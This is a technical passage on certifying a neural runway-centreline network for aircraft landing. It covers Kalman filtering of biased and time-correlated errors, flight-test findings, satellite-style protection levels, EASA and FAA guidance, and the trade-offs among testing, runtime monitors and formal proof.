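Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, object that a bound on average risk "does not exclude failures", and prove overestimation for every input instead. Their method requires a true function that never decreases when an input increases, as braking distance never falls with higher speed. They divide the input space into boxes and build a network that also never decreases, which they ensure by allowing no negative weights. They then train it until its output at the lowest corner of each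 box is at least the true value at the highest corner. For any input x in the box:

f̂(x) ≥ f̂(lowest corner) ≥ f(highest corner) ≥ f(x)

In a test on an aircraft simulation with six inputs, an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 but overestimated only 65% of the time. The network with the guarantee always overestimated, with an error of 309. Adding 300 to the ordinary network's outputs gave an error of 303 and no underestimates in the test, but there was no proof that underestimates were impossible.

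Neither method suits the centreline network. An aircraft can leave the runway on either side, so a deliberate shift would reduce the risk on one side but increase it on the other. The formal proof would also fail, because the true offset does not rise steadily with the brightness of each pixel.

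## Combining the model's outputs over time and with other sensors

A landing aircraft's camera takes several images a second, and the aircraft may also carry satellite navigation and motion sensors. Combining these measurements reduces their random errors but not an error that they all share. A bias that is a small part of the error in one output can therefore be most of the error in the combined estimate.

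### Repeated measurements of a fixed offset

The usual tool for combining measurements is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. In its simplest use, the aircraft rolls parallel to the centreline, so its true offset stays fixed while the centreline network estimates it again and again. The filter stores its current estimate, x̂, and the variance of that estimate, P. Each new output, z, has an error with variance R, and the filter processes it in three steps:

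1. Calculate the gain, K = P ÷ (P + R).
2. Move the estimate towards the new output: x̂ + K × (z − x̂).
3. Reduce the variance to (1 − K) × P.

Suppose R is 0.25 m². After the first frame, the estimate is the network's output and P is 0.25 m². For the second frame the gain is 1/2, so the estimate becomes the average of the two outputs and P falls to 0.125 m². For the third frame the gain is 1/3, and so on. After n frames, the estimate is the average of all n outputs and P is R ÷ n.

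The reported uncertainty, P, depends only on R and the number of frames, not on the network's outputs, so it shrinks at the same rate whether the network is right or wrong.

### The general filter and its assumptions

If the aircraft is moving sideways, x̂ becomes a list of quantities, such as offset and sideways speed, and P becomes a matrix of their variances and covariances. Before each measurement, the filter predicts how both will have changed:

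x̂⁻ = F x̂

P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

F is the movement model, and Q is the covariance of the process noise, meaning movements that the model does not predict, such as those caused by gusts. The filter then corrects the prediction:

K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x̂ = x̂⁻ + K (z − H x̂⁻)

P = (I − K H) P⁻

H converts the state into the measurement the sensors should give, I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. With several sensors, z lists all their measurements and R holds the covariances of their errors. Setting F and H to 1 and Q to 0 gives the fixed-offset case.

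The standard filter makes four assumptions about measurement errors:

- They average zero, whatever the true state.
- Their covariance, R, is known.
- The error at one moment is uncorrelated with the error at any other.
- They are uncorrelated with the process noise and with the error in the starting estimate. A gust that pushes the aircraft sideways and blurs the image at the same moment could break this assumption.

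If these assumptions hold and the movement model is right, no other linear combination of the measurements has a lower mean squared error, even if the errors are not normally distributed. If they are normally distributed, no nonlinear method can do better either. Normality also matters when engineers convert the reported standard deviation into a probability of a large error.

### One hundred frames

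The table shows the result of averaging 100 frames of output from each of three versions of the centreline network, all with a mean squared error of 0.25 m² per frame. An earlier section compared the networks in the top and bottom rows. The middle row adds a version with correlated errors, and the last column gives the uncertainty the filter reports.

| Errors in single frames | Typical error of the average | Standard deviation the filter reports |
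|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 0.5 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Standard deviation 0.5 m, correlation 0.9 between neighbouring frames | 0.21 m | 0.05 m |
| Always 0.5 m too far left | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |

The middle row assumes that the correlation fades with time, so that frames k apart have a correlation of ρᵏ, with ρ = 0.9. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of errors, divided by n². Each frame paired with itself contributes σ². There are n − k pairs of frames that are k apart, and each counts twice, so:

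Variance of the average = (σ² ÷ n²) × [n + 2 Σ (n − k) ρᵏ], summed from k = 1 to n − 1

For 100 frames, the square bracket comes to about 1,720, compared with 100 for independent errors. The variance is 0.25 × 1,720 ÷ 10,000 = 0.043 m², so the standard deviation is 0.21 m. Averaging the 100 frames reduces the variance about as much as averaging six independent ones. For long sequences, correlation multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 19 here.

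In the bottom row, the filter's estimate is ten reported standard deviations from the truth, and more frames would shrink the reported standard deviation without reducing the error. A filter that allows for movement does not remove the bias either. If its gain has settled at K and the bias is b, its average error after each frame is (1 − K) times the previous average error plus K × b. This converges to b for any K between 0 and 1, so changing the gain affects only how quickly the average error reaches b.

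*Consistency Analysis and Improvement of Vision-aided Inertial Navigation* defines a filter as consistent if its errors average zero and their covariance is no larger than the filter calculates. Only the top row of the table meets this definition.

### Bias within a single landing

A filter combines frames from one landing, so the bias that matters is the average error during that landing. The previous section's limit of about 0.04 m on the centreline network's bias applies to the average over all landings. The network could meet that limit and still err to the left throughout some landings and to the right throughout others.

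Suppose half of the 0.25 m² variance comes from differences between landings, such as light and paint, and half from differences between frames of the same landing. Averaging 100 frames nearly eliminates the variance between frames, but the variance between landings leaves a typical error of √0.125, or about 0.35 m, however many frames the filter uses.

The 10,000 test images cannot show how the variance divides, because no two come from the same approach. To set up a filter, engineers also need sequences from many approaches, with the true offset recorded for every frame.

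### Evidence from visual tracking

Engineers often assume zero-mean errors without checking. In *Feature Tracks are not Zero-Mean Gaussian*, Tsuei, Mo and Soatto (2023) checked this assumption for feature tracks, the paths that distinctive points trace across a series of images. Many navigation systems feed these tracks into a Kalman filter. The researchers used known camera positions and depth measurements to calculate where each point should have appeared, and compared this with where conventional, non-neural tracking software had placed it.

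Two trackers were tested on driving videos, images from a robot arm circling small scenes, and simulated flights. The Lucas–Kanade tracker looks for each point near its position in the previous frame and updates its description of the point as it goes. Its errors built up into a steady drift whose direction depended on how the camera moved. The second tracker compares each frame with a description stored when the point first appeared. It mostly avoided this drift, except when the camera circled an object.

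The zero-mean normal assumption did hold for the second tracker when the camera moved mainly forwards, which is also the main motion in a landing. A runway network that estimates position separately from each image also can't accumulate drift as the first tracker does. The results therefore don't imply a bias in the centreline network, but they do show that a mean error can depend on the type and speed of motion. Tsuei and colleagues discarded the worst 10% or 20% of tracks in each data set, so the bias was present even among the better tracks.

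They also point out that inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, do not have perfectly zero-mean errors either. But careful calibration for temperature and alignment makes the zero-mean assumption good enough for filters on safety-critical systems.

### Errors of a neural runway network

Balduzzi and colleagues put a Kalman filter after their runway network. The filter combines the network's position estimates, weighted by its own uncertainty estimates, with a simple model of a descending aircraft. The filter uses no motion sensors or pilot inputs, so only the images can correct it.

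Their report states that the error distributions support the assumption of normal, zero-mean noise. The distributions, which come from training and validation images, are roughly bell-shaped, with departures mostly at the extremes. The zero-mean claim is weaker, because four of the six quantities had detectable biases even after the team left out one runway (see the previous section). The team explains that including that runway would have shifted the estimated glide slope vertically.

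The largest bias, in the vanishing point's horizontal position, was 0.28 of the network's own standard deviation, which is small for a single frame. But if that position were fixed, a filter that assumed independent errors would report a standard deviation smaller than the bias after 13 frames, or about two seconds at the system's six frames a second.

The errors were also correlated over time. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation time, which is roughly how far apart two frames must be to count as uncorrelated. Averaged over the training approaches, it was between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds for the five quantities they list. A correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames would give 3.2 seconds at the same frame rate, so the middle row of the table above is realistic. For one quantity, the correlation time was 6 seconds on one approach to Buochs.

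These figures don't include bias, because the calculation first subtracts the average error of the approach. A network whose estimates were 0.5 m too far left throughout an approach, with independent scatter around that value, would appear to have uncorrelated errors.

To test the filter, the team simulated one straight and one curved approach, 20 times each. They added random errors drawn from the measured distributions to the true values, then ran the filter on the result. It removed most of the noise and left no large outliers. However, the simulated errors were independent from frame to frame, whereas the measured errors were correlated for about three seconds. A plain average over two seconds, or 12 frames, would reduce independent errors of 0.5 m to 0.14 m, but errors with a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.9 only to 0.41 m. The team acknowledges that a full analysis should include the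 correlation and check the uncertainty that the filter reports.

Correlation matters even more for the part of the system that keeps track of which object is the runway. It drops a runway after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection. If the network misses the runway in 10% of frames, independently of one another, and the limit is ten frames, the chance of losing the runway in five minutes is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. If misses instead cluster, so that each has a 90% chance of being followed by another, while the overall rate stays at 10%, the system would lose the runway about seven times in five minutes, on average.

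### What the flights showed

The team flew the system in a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021, making eighteen approaches over two flights. They compared its output with satellite positions, which they assumed were accurate to 10 m. On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3° of the satellite track most of the time, and the filtered estimates had much smaller reported uncertainties than the raw ones.

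On some later approaches, the system gave consistently wrong distances and heights because a database outside the network listed the runway's width slightly wrong. A single camera cannot tell a wide runway far away from a narrow one nearby, so the system needs the listed width. If that width is 5% too small, every distance and height will be 5% too small, or 50 m short at a distance of 1 km. Every frame uses the same width, so filtering can't reduce the error. The glide-slope angle was unaffected because it depends on the ratio of height to distance.

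On another occasion, between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the ends of a runway. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that random false detections would rarely line up in enough consecutive frames to form a track. But the river looked like a runway in frame after frame, so requiring several detections gave little protection.

Eighteen approaches are too few, and a 10 m reference is too coarse, to estimate the network's bias. Public evidence from other systems is also limited. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a collection of runway images, notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

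*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* reports well-calibrated uncertainties for its runway-corner network and argues that the errors should be roughly normal because they come from several independent causes, such as camera noise and lighting. This argument concerns only the shape of the distribution, so the errors could still be centred on a value other than zero. The calibration is also an average over all images, which can hide opposite biases in different conditions.

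### Why a filter can't find its own bias

A Kalman filter's innovations are the differences between each new measurement and the filter's prediction. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest using them to check in flight whether the filter's assumptions hold. This check can work because errors that are correlated over time usually make the innovations correlated too.

Checking whether the innovations average zero cannot reveal a constant bias in the only sensor. If the network's outputs are biased 0.5 m to the left, the filter's estimate settles 0.5 m too far left, and it predicts outputs with the same bias. The innovations, which are the differences between the actual and predicted outputs, then average zero, as they would without a bias.

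A second sensor reveals the bias, but an ordinary filter may still give the biased sensor too much weight. Suppose the aircraft also has unbiased satellite positions whose average has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, while the filter assigns the camera average a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The filter weights each source by 1 divided by its variance, so the camera gets 80% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.4 m too far left. The satellite average alone would have been much more accurate. The table compares the ordinary filter with three remedies.

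| Method | Weight on the camera | Error caused by the 0.5 m bias | Standard deviation the filter reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 80% | 0.40 m | 0.045 m |
| Camera variance multiplied by 19 | 17% | 0.09 m | 0.091 m |
| Bias included in the uncertainty | 4% | 0.02 m | 0.098 m |
| Bias estimated as an extra unknown | 0% | 0 m | 0.100 m |

### Inflating the variance

The simplest remedy for correlated errors is to give the filter a larger R than the network's measured variance. With a correlation of 0.9, multiplying R by 19 makes the filter report 0.22 m after 100 camera frames, close to the true 0.21 m. Engineers need to know the correlation time, and the filter responds more slowly when the aircraft really moves sideways.

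They could instead include the correlation in the filter's model, but the gain in accuracy is small. Even the best weighting of the 100 frames gives a standard deviation of 0.20 m.

Inflating R is a poor way to handle bias, because the reported uncertainty still shrinks towards zero as frames accumulate. After 10,000 camera frames with the inflated R, the filter would report an uncertainty of 0.02 m while its estimate was still wrong by 0.5 m.

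### Including the bias in the uncertainty

The Schmidt–Kalman filter treats the bias as an unknown constant with a known standard deviation. It carries the resulting uncertainty through every calculation without estimating the bias itself. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the filter's reported uncertainty is just over 0.5 m after 100 camera frames and never falls below 0.5 m with the camera alone.

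To use this method, engineers must know how much the bias varies between landings, which they can estimate from the labelled sequences described above. The reported uncertainty may then be too large for the landing system to use, but it will not be falsely small.

### Estimating the bias

Engineers can also add the bias to the quantities that the filter estimates. This needs information from outside the camera, because camera frames alone, however many, cannot separate the bias from the true offset. An output of 0.5 m to the right could mean a true offset of 1 m to the right with the network reading 0.5 m too far left, or a true offset of zero with the network reading 0.5 m too far right.

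With the satellite positions, the filter can estimate the bias to within about 0.11 m. The camera has no weight in the table because, if nothing is known about its bias in advance, it adds nothing to the satellite estimate of a fixed offset. The method helps if the satellite signal then fails, since the filter can continue with corrected camera outputs. This works only while the bias stays the same. A correction learnt in sunlight may be wrong once the aircraft enters a cloud's shadow.

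Some biases can be detected from the aircraft's motion. If the runway width in the database is 5% too small, the aircraft will seem to approach the runway 5% more slowly than it really does. A filter with an independent measurement of ground speed could therefore estimate the error in the width.

The model's tendency to underestimate large offsets needs a different correction. If outputs average 0.75 times the true offset, engineers can set H to 0.75, so that the filter predicts an output of 1.5 m when the aircraft is 2 m from the centreline. The factor must come from test data and remain valid in service.

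### Error bounds from satellite navigation

A similar problem arises with satellite receivers in aircraft, because a faulty signal can be consistently wrong. A receiver with more signals than it needs can check whether they agree, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It can also calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that should hold with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the protection level is larger than the error allowed for the operation, the crew or the autopilot must use another means of navigation.

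Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt this method to a network that locates runway corners. For each direction, the protection level is:

slope × λ + k × σ

The first term covers a fault that the check misses. When one corner is wrong, the set of corners usually fits the runway's known shape less well. Here λ is the largest misfit, apart from noise, that has a non-negligible chance of passing the check, and the slope is the position error per unit of misfit for the most harmful fault. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position estimate and k depends on the allowed risk.

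In simulations with one pixel of noise in each coordinate, the protection levels were large. At 2 km from the runway, the limit on the error along the approach was over 700 m. The sideways and vertical limits were between 24 and 52 m, for a runway 50 m wide. The four corners supply eight coordinates. Estimating three unknowns for position and three for orientation uses six of them, leaving only two for checking. When other sensors supplied the orientation, the limits fell to about 2.5 m sideways, 6 m vertically and less than 140 m along the approach. Using more points on the runway also helped.

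With only four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can cover a fault in one corner but not in two at once. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which makes double faults negligible. But they also list a misidentified runway edge as a possible fault, and this could affect both of the edge's corners at once. If an edge were misidentified in one image in 100,000, that could use up the entire allowed risk of 10⁻⁵. They note that nobody has yet measured these failure rates for neural networks, whereas satellite operators have historical records for satellites.

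The calculation also assumes that the noise averages zero when there is no fault. A small, permanent bias in all four corners is neither zero-mean noise nor a fault in one corner, so the protection level doesn't cover it.

Advanced RAIM, a newer version for receivers that use several satellite systems, does allow for small permanent biases. Engineers set a maximum bias bᵢ for each signal, and the receiver adds the worst case, in which all the biases push the estimate the same way:

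bound = k × σ + Σ |wᵢ| × bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of signal i in the position estimate. For the ordinary filter in the table above, σ is 0.045 m. With normal errors and an allowed risk of 10⁻⁷, k is 5.33, and the first term alone gives a bound of 0.24 m, which is less than the actual error of 0.4 m. Allowing for a camera bias of up to 0.5 m, with a weight of 80%, raises the bound to 0.64 m.

The maximum bias must hold for the landing in progress, so the overall limit of 0.04 m would not be enough. If the network had the 0.9 m night bias from the earlier example, the bound for a night landing would have to be at least 0.96 m.

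## Using the guarantee in a certification case

A certification case is the argument and evidence that an applicant, usually a manufacturer, gives a regulator to show that a system is safe enough. Under existing European guidance, applicants should include a generalisation bound in that evidence, alongside separate work on bias and stability. The bound for the centreline network supports only some of the claims such a case needs.

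### EASA's objectives for the learning process

EASA's current guidance, Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), lists fifteen objectives for the learning process. Nine of them relate to generalisation, bias or stability.

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Set metrics and acceptable levels for bias, variance, stability and robustness, and state the expected performance on each data set |
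| LM-04 | Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds |
| LM-07 | Account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a type of model, and show that training is reproducible |
| LM-08 | Ensure that the chosen model's estimated bias and variance meet the levels set under LM-02 |
| LM-09 | Measure performance on the test set and pass the result to the safety assessment |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, for example when some training data or labels change |
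| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain (ODD) |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause errors |
| LM-14 | Verify the anticipated generalisation bounds with the test set |

EASA doesn't say how small ε or δ must be. It defines the generalisation gap as the absolute difference between E_out and E_in, so a bound under LM-04 has to hold in both directions. For the centreline network, the two-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality raises ε from 0.46 to 0.49 m².

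As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, for n training examples:

gap < √((d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

With 10,000 examples, a δ of 0.001 and a VC dimension of only 1,000, this formula allows the error rate to be up to 55 percentage points higher in service than in training. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data. Until tighter bounds are available, it suggests computing bounds from a large test set.

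If engineers follow that suggestion, LM-14 adds little. A bound made by adding ε to the test score is always above the test score, so the same test set can't refute it. Engineers can make the check meaningful by committing to a figure beforehand, such as a mean squared error in service of at most 0.35 m². The test's bound of 0.31 m² would then confirm the claim, but a bound of 0.40 m² would not.

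The guidance on bias is harder to apply, because the word means different things in different objectives. In LM-07, EASA uses it in the textbook sense, as a property of a whole family of models. In LM-08, EASA measures the chosen model's bias as the mean of the model's "in sample error", and its variance as the variance of that error. If the metric is squared error, this "bias" is the mean squared error, which doesn't distinguish errors that scatter around zero from a constant shift.

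LM-08 is therefore useful only if engineers apply it to the signed error. They should also measure that error on the test set, because EASA defines the in-sample error as the training error, which can be misleadingly small if the model overfits. EASA asks applicants to look for systematic errors in the training data and mitigate them, but LM-08 sets no separate limit for each operating condition.

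Stability also needs its own evidence. A guarantee from a test set applies to one finished network, so it doesn't show how a network retrained on slightly different images would behave (LM-11). The average error already includes the effect of sensor noise that occurs in service, but it can be low even if a little noise moves the output by metres on a few images (LM-12).

### Rules and standards in December 2026

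The Concept Paper is guidance, not law, but EASA already applies it to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that the existing rules don't adequately cover. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compares the European and US approaches. It reports that EASA will at first accept only learned components below assurance Levels A and B, which excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The Level A runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied would not qualify.

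EASA is developing general rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI written in response to the EU's AI Act. It hopes eventually to extend the framework to all of aviation. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second notice was due in 2026, to apply the framework to each aviation domain. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such domain-specific requirements. That month, EASA (2026) gave Asia-Pacific regulators a list of its recent work, which included the first notice but not the second.

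The same list includes a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. EASA (2026) invited comments on the proposal until 12 August.

The matching industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing it and released a draft for consultation in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives June 2027 as the target for its supporting information. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first edition to cover only Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

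The FAA has started from individual applications. It settles new questions through issue papers, which record how a particular applicant may show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process, and would prefer more evaluation of the finished model. It has described six characteristics on which applicants should set requirements and provide evidence:

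- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- expected error in use
- level of confidence
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

A generalisation guarantee is useful in a certification case because it limits the model's expected error at a stated confidence. It doesn't cover the model's sensitivity or its behaviour outside the operational design domain (ODD).

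There seems to be no public record of an approved aircraft product that relied on a generalisation guarantee. The closest case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how Collins can show compliance, but this is not by itself an approval to fly. The function is Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention test results on accuracy and reliability among the evidence, but no generalisation bound.

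The Collins network is also an easier case than a camera network, because it replaces a slower algorithm that can presumably supply the correct answer for as many test inputs as engineers want. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager as saying that an AI traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September paper names no approved product.

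### The guarantee in the W-shaped process

Conventional aerospace development follows a V. Engineers work down from requirements to design, then back up through testing. The W-shaped process adds a second V, so that one covers the data and the trained model and the other covers the version that runs on the aircraft. Cima and colleagues describe the steps, which for the centreline guarantee would go as follows:

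1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide how accurate the offset must be and which errors are dangerous.
2. **Data management.** They collect and label the images, and set aside the 10,000 test images.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the metrics, the formula for ε and the value of δ before training begins.
4. **Model training.** They train candidate networks and choose one using the validation set.
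5. **Learning process verification.** They score that network on the test set, calculate the bound of 0.31 m² and pass the failures they found to the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the network for the aircraft's processor.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They show that the bound still holds for the converted network, and check its running time and memory use.
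8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They confirm that the data met the requirements and that the developers used each set correctly.
9. **Requirements verification.** They test the complete system.

The guarantee is calculated in the fifth step, but it therefore depends on work in almost every step. If the network fails at the fifth step, engineers have to return to the data or the training, which EASA warns may invalidate the test set. Collecting another 10,000 approaches would take about six months for an airline with 400 flights a week, like the one in Durand and colleagues' example.

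Software and hardware engineers normally verify their parts separately. Under the draft ARP6983/ED-324, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, they can't confirm at that stage that the converted network matches the trained one, so they must check this after integrating the converted network.

EASA's documents differ on the bound's role in the safety assessment. In EASA's MLEAP presentation, the wording of LM-04 allows the guarantees themselves to support the safety case. Issue 2 uses the test results from LM-09 instead, and applicants have to explain any difference between the metrics in those tests and the metrics in the bound. For the centreline network, they would have to explain why the bound limits squared error if the safety assessment counts errors above 2 m.

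### Claims and evidence for the centreline network

The table lists six claims that a safety assessment of the centreline network might need. It assumes that the test found no error above 2 m.

| Claim | Evidence | Does the average-error guarantee supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy: mean squared error in service is at most 0.31 m² | Score on 10,000 independent test images, plus ε | Yes |
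| Exceedance rate: errors are above 2 m on at most 0.07% of approaches | Count of such errors in the same test | No, it gives a limit of only 7.7% |
| No overall bias: mean signed error is within 0.05 m of zero | Equivalence test on the signed errors from the same test | No, it gives a limit of only 0.56 m |
| No regional bias: the same holds in each listed condition | Equivalence test in each condition, with roughly 10,000 images for each | No, its limit is 1.8 m at night, and it gives none for a condition on 1% of landings |
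| Error correlation: the filter uses realistic figures for correlation over time and for differences between landings | Labelled image sequences from many approaches | No |
| Data match: the test images represent the landings in service | ODD with frequencies, comparison with the test data, records of conditions in service | No, the guarantee assumes it |

If the data-match claim fails, the claims in every other row may also fail. The engineers therefore have to support the data-match claim first and keep checking it after the system enters service.

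The claims also share one allowance for the chance that an unlucky sample makes any of them false. Suppose the assessment covers ten conditions, which makes 13 statistical claims: one each for average accuracy, exceedance rate and overall bias, and ten for regional bias. With δ = 0.001 for each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 1.3%. Dividing δ by 13 keeps that chance to at most 0.1%, but raises the limit on the exceedance rate from 0.07% to about 0.095%, which may be acceptable.

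The effect on the equivalence test for overall bias is more serious. Its margin grows from about 0.040 m to 0.049 m, almost the whole tolerance of 0.05 m, so even an unbiased network would have about a one-in-five chance of passing. About 13,000 images would restore the original margin.

The claim about regional bias needs the most data. If the ten conditions don't overlap and the errors scatter about equally in each, the engineers need roughly 130,000 images, or more than six years of approaches at 400 flights a week. They could reduce this total by flying more often in rare conditions, by listing fewer conditions, or by showing that the rest of the system can tolerate a larger bias in some conditions.

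### The case for black-box statistics

The black-box test that Durand and colleagues propose examines the function that will run in flight, and it can reveal any sufficiently common fault without anyone having to understand the weights. The usual alternative for software is to measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, which is of little use here. As Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

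If an aircraft makes one landing per flight hour, the test result in the table, 7 × 10⁻⁴ per approach, also meets the regulators' target for a minor failure, which is on the order of 10⁻³. It is 70 times too high for a major failure, where the target is 10⁻⁵, and meeting that target by testing alone would take 690,000 approaches.

Apart from the problem of sample size, black-box testing can miss errors in the data. EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. For example, if a surveying mistake shifted every label, only a review of how the engineers produced the labels would reveal it. Supporters of black-box testing can accept this and review the data as part of the test, but the certification case then depends on the development process as well as the measured score.

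### The case for a trusted monitor

ASTM International, another standards body, describes a different approach, called runtime assurance, in its standard practice F3269. The complex function, here the network, can remain untrusted. A simpler monitor, developed to the level of assurance the hazard requires, checks for unsafe behaviour and switches control to a trusted backup when necessary. For a landing aircraft, the backup might be an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and makes another approach.

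A modest monitor could make up the shortfall left by testing. If it misses one in a hundred errors above 2 m, the limit on undetected errors falls from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, which is within the target for a major failure.

To show with 99.9% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of large errors, engineers need to see it catch about 690 of them without missing one. If the network makes such errors on 7 in 10,000 approaches, collecting 690 would take about a million approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly. The monitor therefore saves effort only if engineers can create realistic errors artificially. Artificial errors are reasonable evidence for a monitor that compares the network's output with an independent position, since engineers can add false offsets to the output. They are much less convincing for a monitor that looks for unusual images, because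 it may miss exactly the images that mislead the network.

A monitor may also have to be as complex as the network it checks. No short rule can confirm from the pixels that an aircraft is 1 m right of the centreline, so a monitor that uses the same image needs its own vision software, which raises the same assurance problems.

An independent sensor avoids this but has to be accurate. Suppose satellite navigation gives the offset to within 1 m, and the monitor rejects any network output that differs from the satellite value by more than 1 m. Every accepted output is then within 2 m of the truth. But when the satellite value is wrong by 1 m, the monitor rejects about half the outputs of a network whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. More accurate satellite navigation would cause fewer false alarms, but it could also be accurate enough to replace the camera.

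A monitor is useful where a coarse check is enough to prevent an accident and the network supplies the finer accuracy. It also needs a backup that is available when the network fails the check, and a go-around may not be possible late in the landing roll. Even with a backup, the monitor does not catch small biases. When the satellite position is accurate, a network that always places the aircraft 0.5 m too far left would pass the check on every frame.

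Adding a monitor may not reduce the paperwork for the network either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not lower a learned component's assurance level merely because the component is part of a larger system.

### The case for formal proof

A proof that covers every input applies to rare failures as well as common ones, so it is the only one of these approaches that could, in principle, show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ without billions of test flights. EASA calls formal methods promising for checking robustness under LM-13, but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations.

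A local proof might show that changing every pixel of a given test image by up to two grey levels can't move the centreline network's output by more than 0.1 m. If the output for that image was 0.5 m wrong, it will still be between 0.4 and 0.6 m wrong for all the altered versions. The proof therefore shows that the output is stable, but not that it is accurate. It also doesn't cover the next landing, whose image will differ from every test image by far more than two grey levels. Accuracy can't be proved for all landings, because no formula gives the true offset for every possible image.

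Local proofs are still useful for finding weaknesses. When a proof fails, the solver may return a disturbed image that causes a large error, and EASA suggests adding such images to the training data. Engineers then have to retrain the network and recalculate its guarantee.

Proof is much easier for the monitor than for the network. The satellite check above consists of one subtraction and one comparison, and engineers can prove that its code never accepts an output more than 2 m from the true position as long as the satellite position is within 1 m of the true position. How often the satellite position is that accurate still has to be estimated statistically, but satellite operators have years of records for this.
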